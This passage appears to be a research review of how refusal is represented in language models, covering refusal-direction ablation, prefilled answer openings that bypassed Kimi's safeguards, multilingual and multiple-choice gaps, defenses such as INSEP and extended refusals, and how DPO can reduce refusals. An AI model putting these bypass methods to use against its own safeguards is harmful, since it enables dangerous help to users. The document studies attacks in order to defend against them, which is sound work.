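To explain the similarity, they used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active across all kinds of refusal, while others belonged to one style or subject. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is compatible with a large shared part. For example, two directions have a similarity of exactly 0.5 if each is the sum of the same shared part and its own private part, and all three parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other. Steering along either direction adds the shared part.

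Ablation revealed more of the differences. After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. The researchers also pooled requests that each model had refused and counted how many it stopped refusing after they removed a direction.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
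| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Refusals to assist crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistaken refusals of harmless requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures for general safety refusals are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. The same paper reports that safety refusals collapsed when this direction was ablated, and Arditi and colleagues stopped nearly all of Llama 3 8B's refusals with a similar one. The pool includes non-safety refusals, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not a figure as low as 1.8%. The result for the mixture is easier to interpret, because one well-chosen direction still removes most refusals of every kind. Refusal training therefore remains easy to reverse.

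### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so they warned that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal.

They compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because a chat template adds a few tokens after the request, and the activations at both can reflect the entire request. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, when it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they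 resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations thus tracked harmfulness at the earlier position and the decision to refuse at the later one.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore adds a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so a model that recognizes harm has to respond with a word of agreement. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

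Because the two signals are separate, a model can stop refusing a request and still represent it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes the harmfulness signal. A detector built on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content.

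Similar failures occur across languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three chat models in 18 languages, grouped by how much training text exists for them. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with translated harmful requests rose from about 8% in the group with the most text to over 70% in the two groups with the least. Yet in all but the lowest-resourced group, a simple classifier trained on the activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

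Classifier scores like these can mislead, because a classifier may pick up particular words instead of harmfulness. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions for Olmo 3 7B at 39 points in its training. Even at the start, when the network had learned almost nothing, the directions separated harmful from harmless test requests with a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the test requests lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The steering tests by Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence because they changed the model's answers.

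Asking a question as multiple choice can also keep a model from starting to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, both as open questions and as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open form. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple choice. For harmless questions, it was about 0.03. The corresponding difference in Qwen was much weaker and noisier.

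Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are components that carry information between token positions. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had little effect on either. This supports some competition, but refusal recovered only slightly. Some of that rise may also have come from the letter's lost probability, which had to go to other tokens. Disabling random heads is a weak control for this because it barely changed the letter's probability.

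Multiple choice is an easy way to elicit a fact, though a letter conveys much less than a written explanation. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite Góral and colleagues, who found that when every option is wrong, chat models tend to pick one anyway, while base models decline more readily. The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to have made an answer easier to elicit, but the answers were wrong rather than dangerous, and training to follow instructions could explain the change without safety training.

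### Refusal before safety training

If safety training created the refusal direction, a base model should not have a working version of it. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, tested this by taking directions from the base and chat versions of the same model, then adding and ablating them in the base model.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction also affected refusals in the base model. Adding it raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and also made them refuse harmless ones. Ablating it nearly eliminated the refusals they already produced. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that these two base models already had.

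LLaMA 1 7B gave a different result. Its developers collected nearly all its training text before the release of ChatGPT, so the text should contain few chatbot refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Adding a refusal direction produced more refusals, but ablating one did not remove them. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, ablation worked with the direction computed from Vicuna but not with the one from the base model. Chat training may therefore have built part of Vicuna's refusal mechanism. LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes just repeats the request, which could make its refusals harder to analyze.

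The evidence from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 against the idea that safety training creates the refusal direction is also weak, because their "base" versions may not be strictly free of safety training. Commenters on the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. If such data taught the base models to refuse, training against harmful behavior could still have created the refusal direction during pretraining.

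Two other comparisons fit the view that chat training builds on something the model learned in pretraining. Arditi and colleagues examined four base models and found that harmful requests already activated the direction they had computed from the matching chat models. Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions from late in Olmo's pretraining had a modest effect on refusals when added to the finished chat model, while directions from any stage after pretraining had a much larger one. LessWrong's automated filter rejected their post, so their result deserves little weight. Chat training may also have produced the difference either by adding something new or by shifting all the model's activations so that an older direction no longer lined up with the same feature.

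The transfer experiments also allow a rough comparison of how hard it is to get past refusal before and after chat training. Ablating one direction stopped most refusals in both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Measured by the number of directions removed, refusal was equally hard to get past in both versions. However, Kissane and colleagues counted refusal phrases and did not check whether the base models then gave usable harmful answers, so they did not measure how hard it is to elicit the behavior itself.

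## Why refusal training produces a compact switch, and whether it must

Chat models refuse requests about many unrelated subjects, yet removing one direction from their activations stops most of these refusals. Safety training could have produced something more spread out, such as a separate mechanism for each subject. One explanation for the single direction is that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) shows Llama 2 7B opening its refusals with nearly the same sentence whether the request concerns shoplifting or stealing cryptocurrency. If this repetition is the cause, the compact switch is a by-product of how developers write their training examples, and varying the words should make refusal harder to remove.

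### How repeated openings concentrate what a model learns

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works this idea out from the loss on the first token of a refusal. Fine-tuning lowers −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability that the model gives to the refusal's first token, *r*. The model computes this probability by comparing its last activation *h* with an output vector *w* for each token in its vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more probable. The change in *h* that lowers the loss fastest is then

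w_r − Σₖ p(k)w_k

This moves the activation toward the output vector of the desired first token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts.

Suppose a model can open its answers only with "Sure" or "I", and every refusal in the training data opens with "I". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 for one harmful request, the step is w_I − (0.9w_Sure + 0.1w_I) = 0.9(w_I − w_Sure). If it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 for another, the step is 0.6(w_I − w_Sure). Both steps point in the same direction, even if the requests have nothing in common. Refusals that opened with different words would produce steps in different directions.

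Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively spreads over. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix *M*, its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, and

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A set of vectors has a stable rank of 1 if they all lie on one line, and 5 if they spread equally over five perpendicular directions. Directions along which the vectors barely extend add almost nothing to the stable rank.

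Labunets first calculates the stable rank of the training targets. Each refusal becomes a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are the numbers of refusals that open with each token, and they add up to the total number of refusals. The stable rank is this total divided by the largest squared singular value, so it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that open with the most common token. The table shows this calculation for 100 refusals.

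| Openings | Largest share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One opening, used 100 times | 1.00 | 1 |
| Five openings, used 20 times each | 0.20 | 5 |
| Five openings, used 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5 times | 0.80 | 1.25 |

A developer who adds four new openings but rarely uses them gains very little.

The training steps spread out less than the targets do, because every step also moves the model away from what it would otherwise have written. If the output vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the model would have opened every answer with "Sure", then the steps for *m* equally common refusal openings have a stable rank of 2m/(m + 1). This is 1 for a single opening and about 1.67 for five, and it never reaches 2. Real output vectors overlap and real predictions vary between requests, so the ceiling will differ in practice.

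Ablation works best with directions from the middle layers, so the effect also has to travel back to them from the last layer. Labunets proves that the stable rank changes by at most a factor of κ² per layer, assuming that the same linear map carries every example's gradient from one layer to the layer before. Here κ is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any vector. If κ is 2, the stable rank could change by a factor of 4 over one layer and 65,536 over eight, so the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. In a real model the map also differs from prompt to prompt, so only experiments can settle whether varied openings affect the middle layers.

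### Experiments on a one-billion-parameter model

Labunets tested the theory on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, and ablating a direction computed from its own activations made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablation removed some of the refusals. Ablation removed more after the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning, although the direction hardly changed.

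This is weak evidence that safety training creates the refusal direction, because the base model had few refusals for ablation to remove. The test could hardly have detected a mechanism that was already there. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the chat model's direction to the base model, which produced refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. Labunets accepts that OLMo's base model may contain a refusal mechanism that the method misses.

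To test whether refusal training pushes activations along the refusal direction, Labunets then took the finished chat model, made one tiny training step toward the first token of a refusal, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the weights before the next example. On average the activations moved toward refusal. Steps toward random English words, or toward the answers the model gave after ablation, moved them the opposite way. Across 60 prompts, the changes had a stable rank of roughly 1 to 3. The differences between the model's activations on harmful requests and its average activation on harmless ones had a similar stable rank.

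The match was only partial. At layer 7, where ablation worked well, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The steps also started from a model that already refused, so they show what further refusal training would do, which may differ from what the original training did.

In one experiment, Labunets then raised the number of possible refusal openings from 1 to 16 while keeping the same 80 harmful requests. The stable rank of the gradients rose too. It soon leveled off in the last layer, as expected when the model's own predictions don't change, but at layer 7 it was about 2.3 times as high as in the last layer. The benefit of varied openings therefore reaches the middle layers.

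A second experiment compared groups of 80 requests that the model refused, chosen so that some groups had more varied refusal openings than others. Ablation removed slightly fewer refusals in the more varied groups. But the requests also differed between groups, so a wider range of subjects could explain the result.

The third experiment avoided that problem by changing only the refusals. Labunets fine-tuned copies of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets measured each at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. Over the full training runs, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5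 points with 16.

That is the best evidence that repeated openings matter, but it is weak. The two runs differ by seven refusals on 40 questions. The chat model could already refuse harmful requests, so the new refusals may have relied partly on its existing mechanism. Ablation also became less effective in both runs as training went on, which the number of openings doesn't explain.

The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, but developers also train refusals with preference data and reinforcement learning. It also ignores every token after the first. The attacks removed a single direction, and Labunets tested it on the same prompts used to compute it. An attacker who removed several directions might cancel the benefit of a higher stable rank.

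Repeated openings probably aren't the whole explanation either. Labunets cites work in which researchers steered a model's topic, sentiment or factuality, none of which has a stock opening. Models seem to represent many properties compactly without any safety training, so the refusal mechanism may be compact anyway, and repetitive refusals may only make it more so.

### Adversarial training: a mixed result

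Disturbing the model's internal computations during safety training might also spread refusal out, by keeping the model from relying on one fragile signal. In adversarial training, developers search for small disturbances that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well despite them. The disturbances can be added to the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the words of the prompt, or, in latent adversarial training, to the activations of a later layer.

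Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with two copies, each given one of the two kinds of extra training. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they subtracted the activations on the harmless request from those on the harmful one, then calculated how much of the variation in these differences each perpendicular component explained. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

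| Training | First component | Second component | Refusals after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% (16.9–23.9%) |
| Plus adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% (33.9–42.3%) |
| Plus latent adversarial training | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% (13.7–20.1%) |

Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training concentrated about 74% of the variation in two components, compared with 54% for ordinary safety training. They had expected the adversarial training to disperse refusal.

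The three models have similar stable ranks, though. If these percentages are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is one over the first component's share, or about 2.0 for ordinary safety training, 2.3 with adversarial training on embeddings and 1.9 with latent adversarial training. Most of what latent adversarial training added went into the second component. The ranking fits Labunets's prediction that refusal is easier to remove when the stable rank is lower, but three such close values are weak support for it.

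The data from Abbas and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is 3.5 percentage points, or 18 requests out of 520. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of that gap is about 2.4 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

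The result for embeddings is much clearer. That model still refused 198 of the 520 requests after ablation, compared with 106 for the ordinary chat model. More training against harmful requests made refusals harder to remove in this case, so extra safety training does not always make them easier to switch off.

Even this advantage was partly due to a weak attack. In all three models, the direction from the model with latent adversarial training removed more refusals than the directions from the other two. An attacker who used it on the model trained with disturbed embeddings would therefore leave fewer than 38.1% of the refusals in place. Latent adversarial training may have given the attacker a more accurate estimate of a direction that the three models largely share.

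### The first few words of an answer

Refusal is also compact in that much of it depends on how the answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found, as Labunets summarizes it, that safety fine-tuning changes the first tokens of the answer most.

The loss used in fine-tuning suggests why refusal training produces a compact switch. Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%. The loss on that word is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, so training strongly raises its probability. After the refusal's opening words, the model's general knowledge of English might already give the next word a probability of 90%. The loss there is only 0.15 bits, so training changes that prediction little. If the examples also contain no answers that begin helpfully and then turn into refusals, the model never learns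 to refuse after it has started to help.

Someone who can write the beginning of the model's answer can therefore skip the part that safety training changed most. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested this for the research organization FAR.AI on a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers began its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

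This is strong evidence that safety training can be easy to reverse, measured by the length of added text. The attack involved no retraining and no search for new wording for each request, though it does require an interface that lets the user write part of the answer. The result is not evidence that safety training made harmful help easier to obtain, since a helpful-only version of Kimi would presumably have needed no added text.

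Other models resist supplied openings much better. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried a different set of openings on Qwen2.5 7B and scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1. The ordinary chat model averaged only 0.10. Developers can also train against the weakness. Qi and colleagues proposed adding examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then recovers. Brugere and colleagues included similar examples in a defense that lowered Qwen's score to 0.02. They used different openings for training and testing, so the model had not simply memorized the test openings.

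### Do longer refusals resist ablation?

Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the form of the refusal. They wrote "extended refusals", which begin with a neutral overview of the subject, then decline the request and explain the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,289 of these, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. Then they computed and ablated a new refusal direction for each fine-tuned model.

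| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Ablation also did more damage to the models with extended refusals. Llama's share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89.1%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. The smallest Qwen model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the models' other abilities. If so, an attacker could not remove a model's refusals without making it less useful.

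These are large effects, and they fit the theory about openings, because an overview of phishing and an overview of shoplifting start with different words. But the new refusals were also longer and gave reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of varied openings. The comparison models also received no extra fine-tuning, so some of the improvement might have come from training on 4,289 more refusals of any kind.

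Another doubt is that the attack may use activations from too early. It computes its direction from activations on the prompt, before the answer starts, but a model trained on extended refusals begins with an overview and declines only later. Its activations on the prompt may therefore contain little information about the refusal. An attacker who used activations from later in the answer might find a direction that works.

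It is still unclear whether the defense withstands stronger attacks. In their survey of earlier evaluations, Brugere and colleagues report that the defense's developers tested it only against ablation and did not compare it with rival defenses. Brugere and colleagues' own benchmark covers seven other defenses but not this one.

Refusal scores need careful reading because a broken model can score low on harm simply by giving little help of any kind. In the benchmark, one defense kept the average harm score of Qwen2.5 7B at or below 0.12 under every attack, but only 53% of the model's answers addressed the question asked. Abu Shairah and colleagues used a judge that labeled answers safe or unsafe, so some of the answers they counted as refusals may have been vague or incoherent.

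### Hiding the direction from an attacker

INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues developed, takes a different route from extended refusals. It makes the refusal direction harder to estimate, by training the model until its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along that direction. It measures the separation between the two groups as

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

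If the averages are 4 units apart and each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 16/2 = 8. If the averages are moved to 1 unit apart, it falls to 0.5. Removing the distinction entirely would also remove refusal, so the training adds terms that preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Any refusal that survives must depend on something other than the difference between the averages.

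The table gives average harm scores for Qwen2.5 7B with INSEP and two of the other defenses. One is a later version of latent adversarial training. The other, refusal feature adversarial training, teaches the model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing.

| Attack | No added defense | Latent adversarial training | Refusal feature adversarial training | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
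| Removing one direction | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Removing it with an offset | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Removing several directions | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Supplying the opening of the answer | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

INSEP kept harm low under all five attacks while the model still answered harmless questions normally. Across eight models from six families, it also had the best average score on a measure that combines low harm with useful answers. A model can therefore refuse reliably without a refusal direction that these attacks can find and remove, so training doesn't have to produce the compact switch, although the switch is common.

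The defense's own developers reported this result, and the attackers' example requests came mostly from the same collections as the training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses gradient descent to search for a new direction on the defended model, a method Wollschläger and colleagues used on ordinary chat models. The protection also disappears if the attacker retrains the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, the harm score was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

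In the same table, latent adversarial training lowered harm under simple ablation from 0.80 to 0.61. This is further evidence that such training does not always make refusal easier to remove, although the automated search was as successful as before and the training made some of Qwen's answers less coherent.

On Qwen, refusal feature adversarial training did worse than no added defense under three of the five attacks. With supplied openings, the harm score rose from 0.10 to 0.53. Harmful answers were therefore easier to elicit after this extra training than after ordinary safety training alone. The result may be specific to Qwen and to the default settings that Brugere and colleagues used, since on Llama 3.2 1B the same defense lowered the harm score under the most effective weight edit from 0.83 to 0.64. They did not test a helpful-only model. They also did not fine-tune Qwen on ordinary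 data for the same length of time, so the higher harm scores may have come from the additional fine-tuning and not from training against harm.

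## Training on preferred and rejected answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the goal of RLHF: earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. They showed that the model that best meets this goal gives answer *y* to request *x* the probability

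π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, *r* the reward, β the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) a factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels when one compares two answers. What remains is the DPO loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

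L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, and it does not otherwise depend on how probable either answer is. With β = 0.1, widening the gap by 10 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss is the same whether the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 10 while the rejected answer's stays the same, or the preferred answer's falls by 5 while the rejected answer's falls by 15.

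### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to stop GPT-2 medium, a small early model with no safety training, from writing insults and obscenities. (A different Lee led the work on Waluigi emergence.) They looked for the source of the toxic text in the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Each neuron in such a layer has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, and the layer adds

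Σᵢ f(kᵢ·x)vᵢ

to the activation *x*. The function *f* is close to zero for negative inputs, so the key vector determines when a neuron is active and the value vector determines what it contributes.

To find the toxic neurons, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic online comments from the model's last-layer activations. They used the classifier's weights as a toxicity direction and picked out the 128 value vectors most similar to it. They found that these vectors made obscenities and insults more probable. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

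DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic value vectors, whose cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99, as it did for all the model's other weights. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less closely. When the researchers strengthened the key vectors of 7 of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

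This is good evidence that DPO can suppress a behavior without removing it, and that a small change can reverse the suppression. But it doesn't suggest that DPO made toxic text easier to elicit, because the original GPT-2 wrote equally toxic text without modification, while eliciting it after DPO required changing 7 neurons. The toxic vectors also came from pretraining, which counts against the idea that DPO created them.

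### Corrections to the toxicity study

Later work has changed the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. In each pretrained model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Changing only the toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
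|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. A little over half moved the activations away from the toxicity direction, and the rest moved them toward it. Thousands of small shifts can add up to movement along one direction, so this fits the argument in *D-STEER* (Raina, 2025) that DPO works mainly through a narrow set of directions.

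The correction does not undermine the reversal result, because strengthening a few toxic neurons can outweigh whatever DPO changed elsewhere, even if DPO did not work by reducing those neurons' activity. Yang and colleagues also suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring toxicity back, but their experiments tested how DPO reduces toxicity, not how easily it returns.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, did test that, using the preference pairs from the original toxicity study. DPO lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.513 to 0.224, and retraining on 10 toxic examples raised it to 0.357. Retraining therefore restored about 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed, compared with 25% for Gemma 2B. Their own training method, which also makes the activations for toxic and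 harmless text hard to tell apart, was harder to reverse. Retraining restored 29% in GPT-2 and 15% in Gemma.

Under an automated search for adversarial prompts, the DPO-trained GPT-2 reached a toxicity of 0.660, while the original model scored 0.513 on ordinary test prompts. This difference doesn't show that DPO made toxic text easier to elicit, because only the DPO-trained model's score comes from an adversarial search. A fair comparison would run an equally strong search on both models. The same attack raised Gemma's toxicity only from 0.244 to 0.269.

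### How a third answer can gain

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap, both answers can become less probable during training, in which case some other answer must become more probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones, such as a harmful answer in place of a refusal.

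*MetaSteer* (2026) shows that when each answer is a single token, the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens' log-probabilities equals *h·(w₊ − w₋)*, where *h* is the last activation and *w₊* and *w₋* are the two tokens' output vectors. DPO therefore pushes the activation along *w₊ − w₋*. The corresponding step in supervised fine-tuning also pushes the activation away from other tokens the model was likely to write. The DPO step has no such term, so nothing in it keeps the probability of a third answer low.

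Suppose a model can answer a harmful request with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and that their output vectors lie on a single line, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the activation by 1 − 2 = −1, which is toward "Yes". Each such step lowers the score for "No" by 1 and for "Never" by 2, and raises the score for "Yes" by 1. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives:

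| | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" (unwanted) | Gap, log(No/Never) | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.693 |
| After one step | 48% | 16% | 36% | 1.11 | 0.644 |
| After two steps | 15% | 2% | 83% | 2.11 | 0.598 |

The DPO loss falls at each step as "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", even though the model's chance of complying rises from 5% to 83%. The loss after one step would be the same for a model that answered "No" 71% of the time, "Never" 24% and "Yes" 5%.

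The example changes only the activation. Razin and colleagues prove that if training on a single one-token pair changed only the output vectors, the preferred token's probability would never fall. It can fall because all the possible answers share one activation.

The same pattern appeared in real models. Training OLMo 1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01. After 5 training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average. By step 25, however, the probabilities that had risen most were those of other ways of writing "no", such as the lower-case version. The harmful shift was temporary in this case, so the outcome can depend on when training stops.

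### When refusal training reduces refusals

To test the effect on safety training, the researchers took the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two answers from each model for each of about 370 unsafe requests. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, they used a reward model to pick the preferred one. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

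After one pass of DPO through this data, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. In one case, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote it after training on those two refusals.

The reward model's taste in refusals doesn't explain the result, since choosing between similar answers at random had much the same effect. That also limits the example above, in which training goes wrong because it favors a milder refusal over a firmer one. For longer answers, the analysis points to how much the two answers' activations overlap. Let S⁺ be the sum of the last-layer activations over all positions in the preferred answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score,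 is

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

Roughly, the first term reflects how much probability the preferred answer loses when training pushes down the rejected answer, and the second reflects how much it gains when the model trains on it directly. If S⁺ = (2, 1) and S⁻ = (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2, and displacement is likely. If S⁻ is (−1, 1), the score is −1 − 5 = −6, and the preferred answer should gain probability.

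The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted a general preference dataset by the score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. The CHES score partly reflects length, because a longer rejected answer adds more terms to S⁻. Razin and colleagues therefore corrected for length before using the score to filter the safety data.

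### The fix, and what happened to it later

Their main fix was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, fewer than 20 pairs. Most of the high-scoring pairs were two refusals or two harmful answers. They compared this filtering with adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, and with using human-labeled pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer. All three methods prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did. The table shows how the average log-probability of the preferred answers changed.

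| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Displacement still occurred with filtering, and the preferred refusals lost most of their probability. The models nevertheless refused more often, presumably because that probability went to other refusals. A falling probability for the preferred answer is therefore a poor sign, on its own, that a model will refuse less often.

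*Suan* (2026) similarly reports that the likelihood of the preferred answers fell sharply when Gemma 2 was trained with DPO, although DPO was among the best methods for harmlessness in its tests. The DPO-trained models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. The refusal experiment was unusual in that its data consisted mostly of pairs of near-identical refusals. Developers who sample both answers from a model that already refuses will tend to produce such pairs, so the problem could recur in later rounds of safety training.

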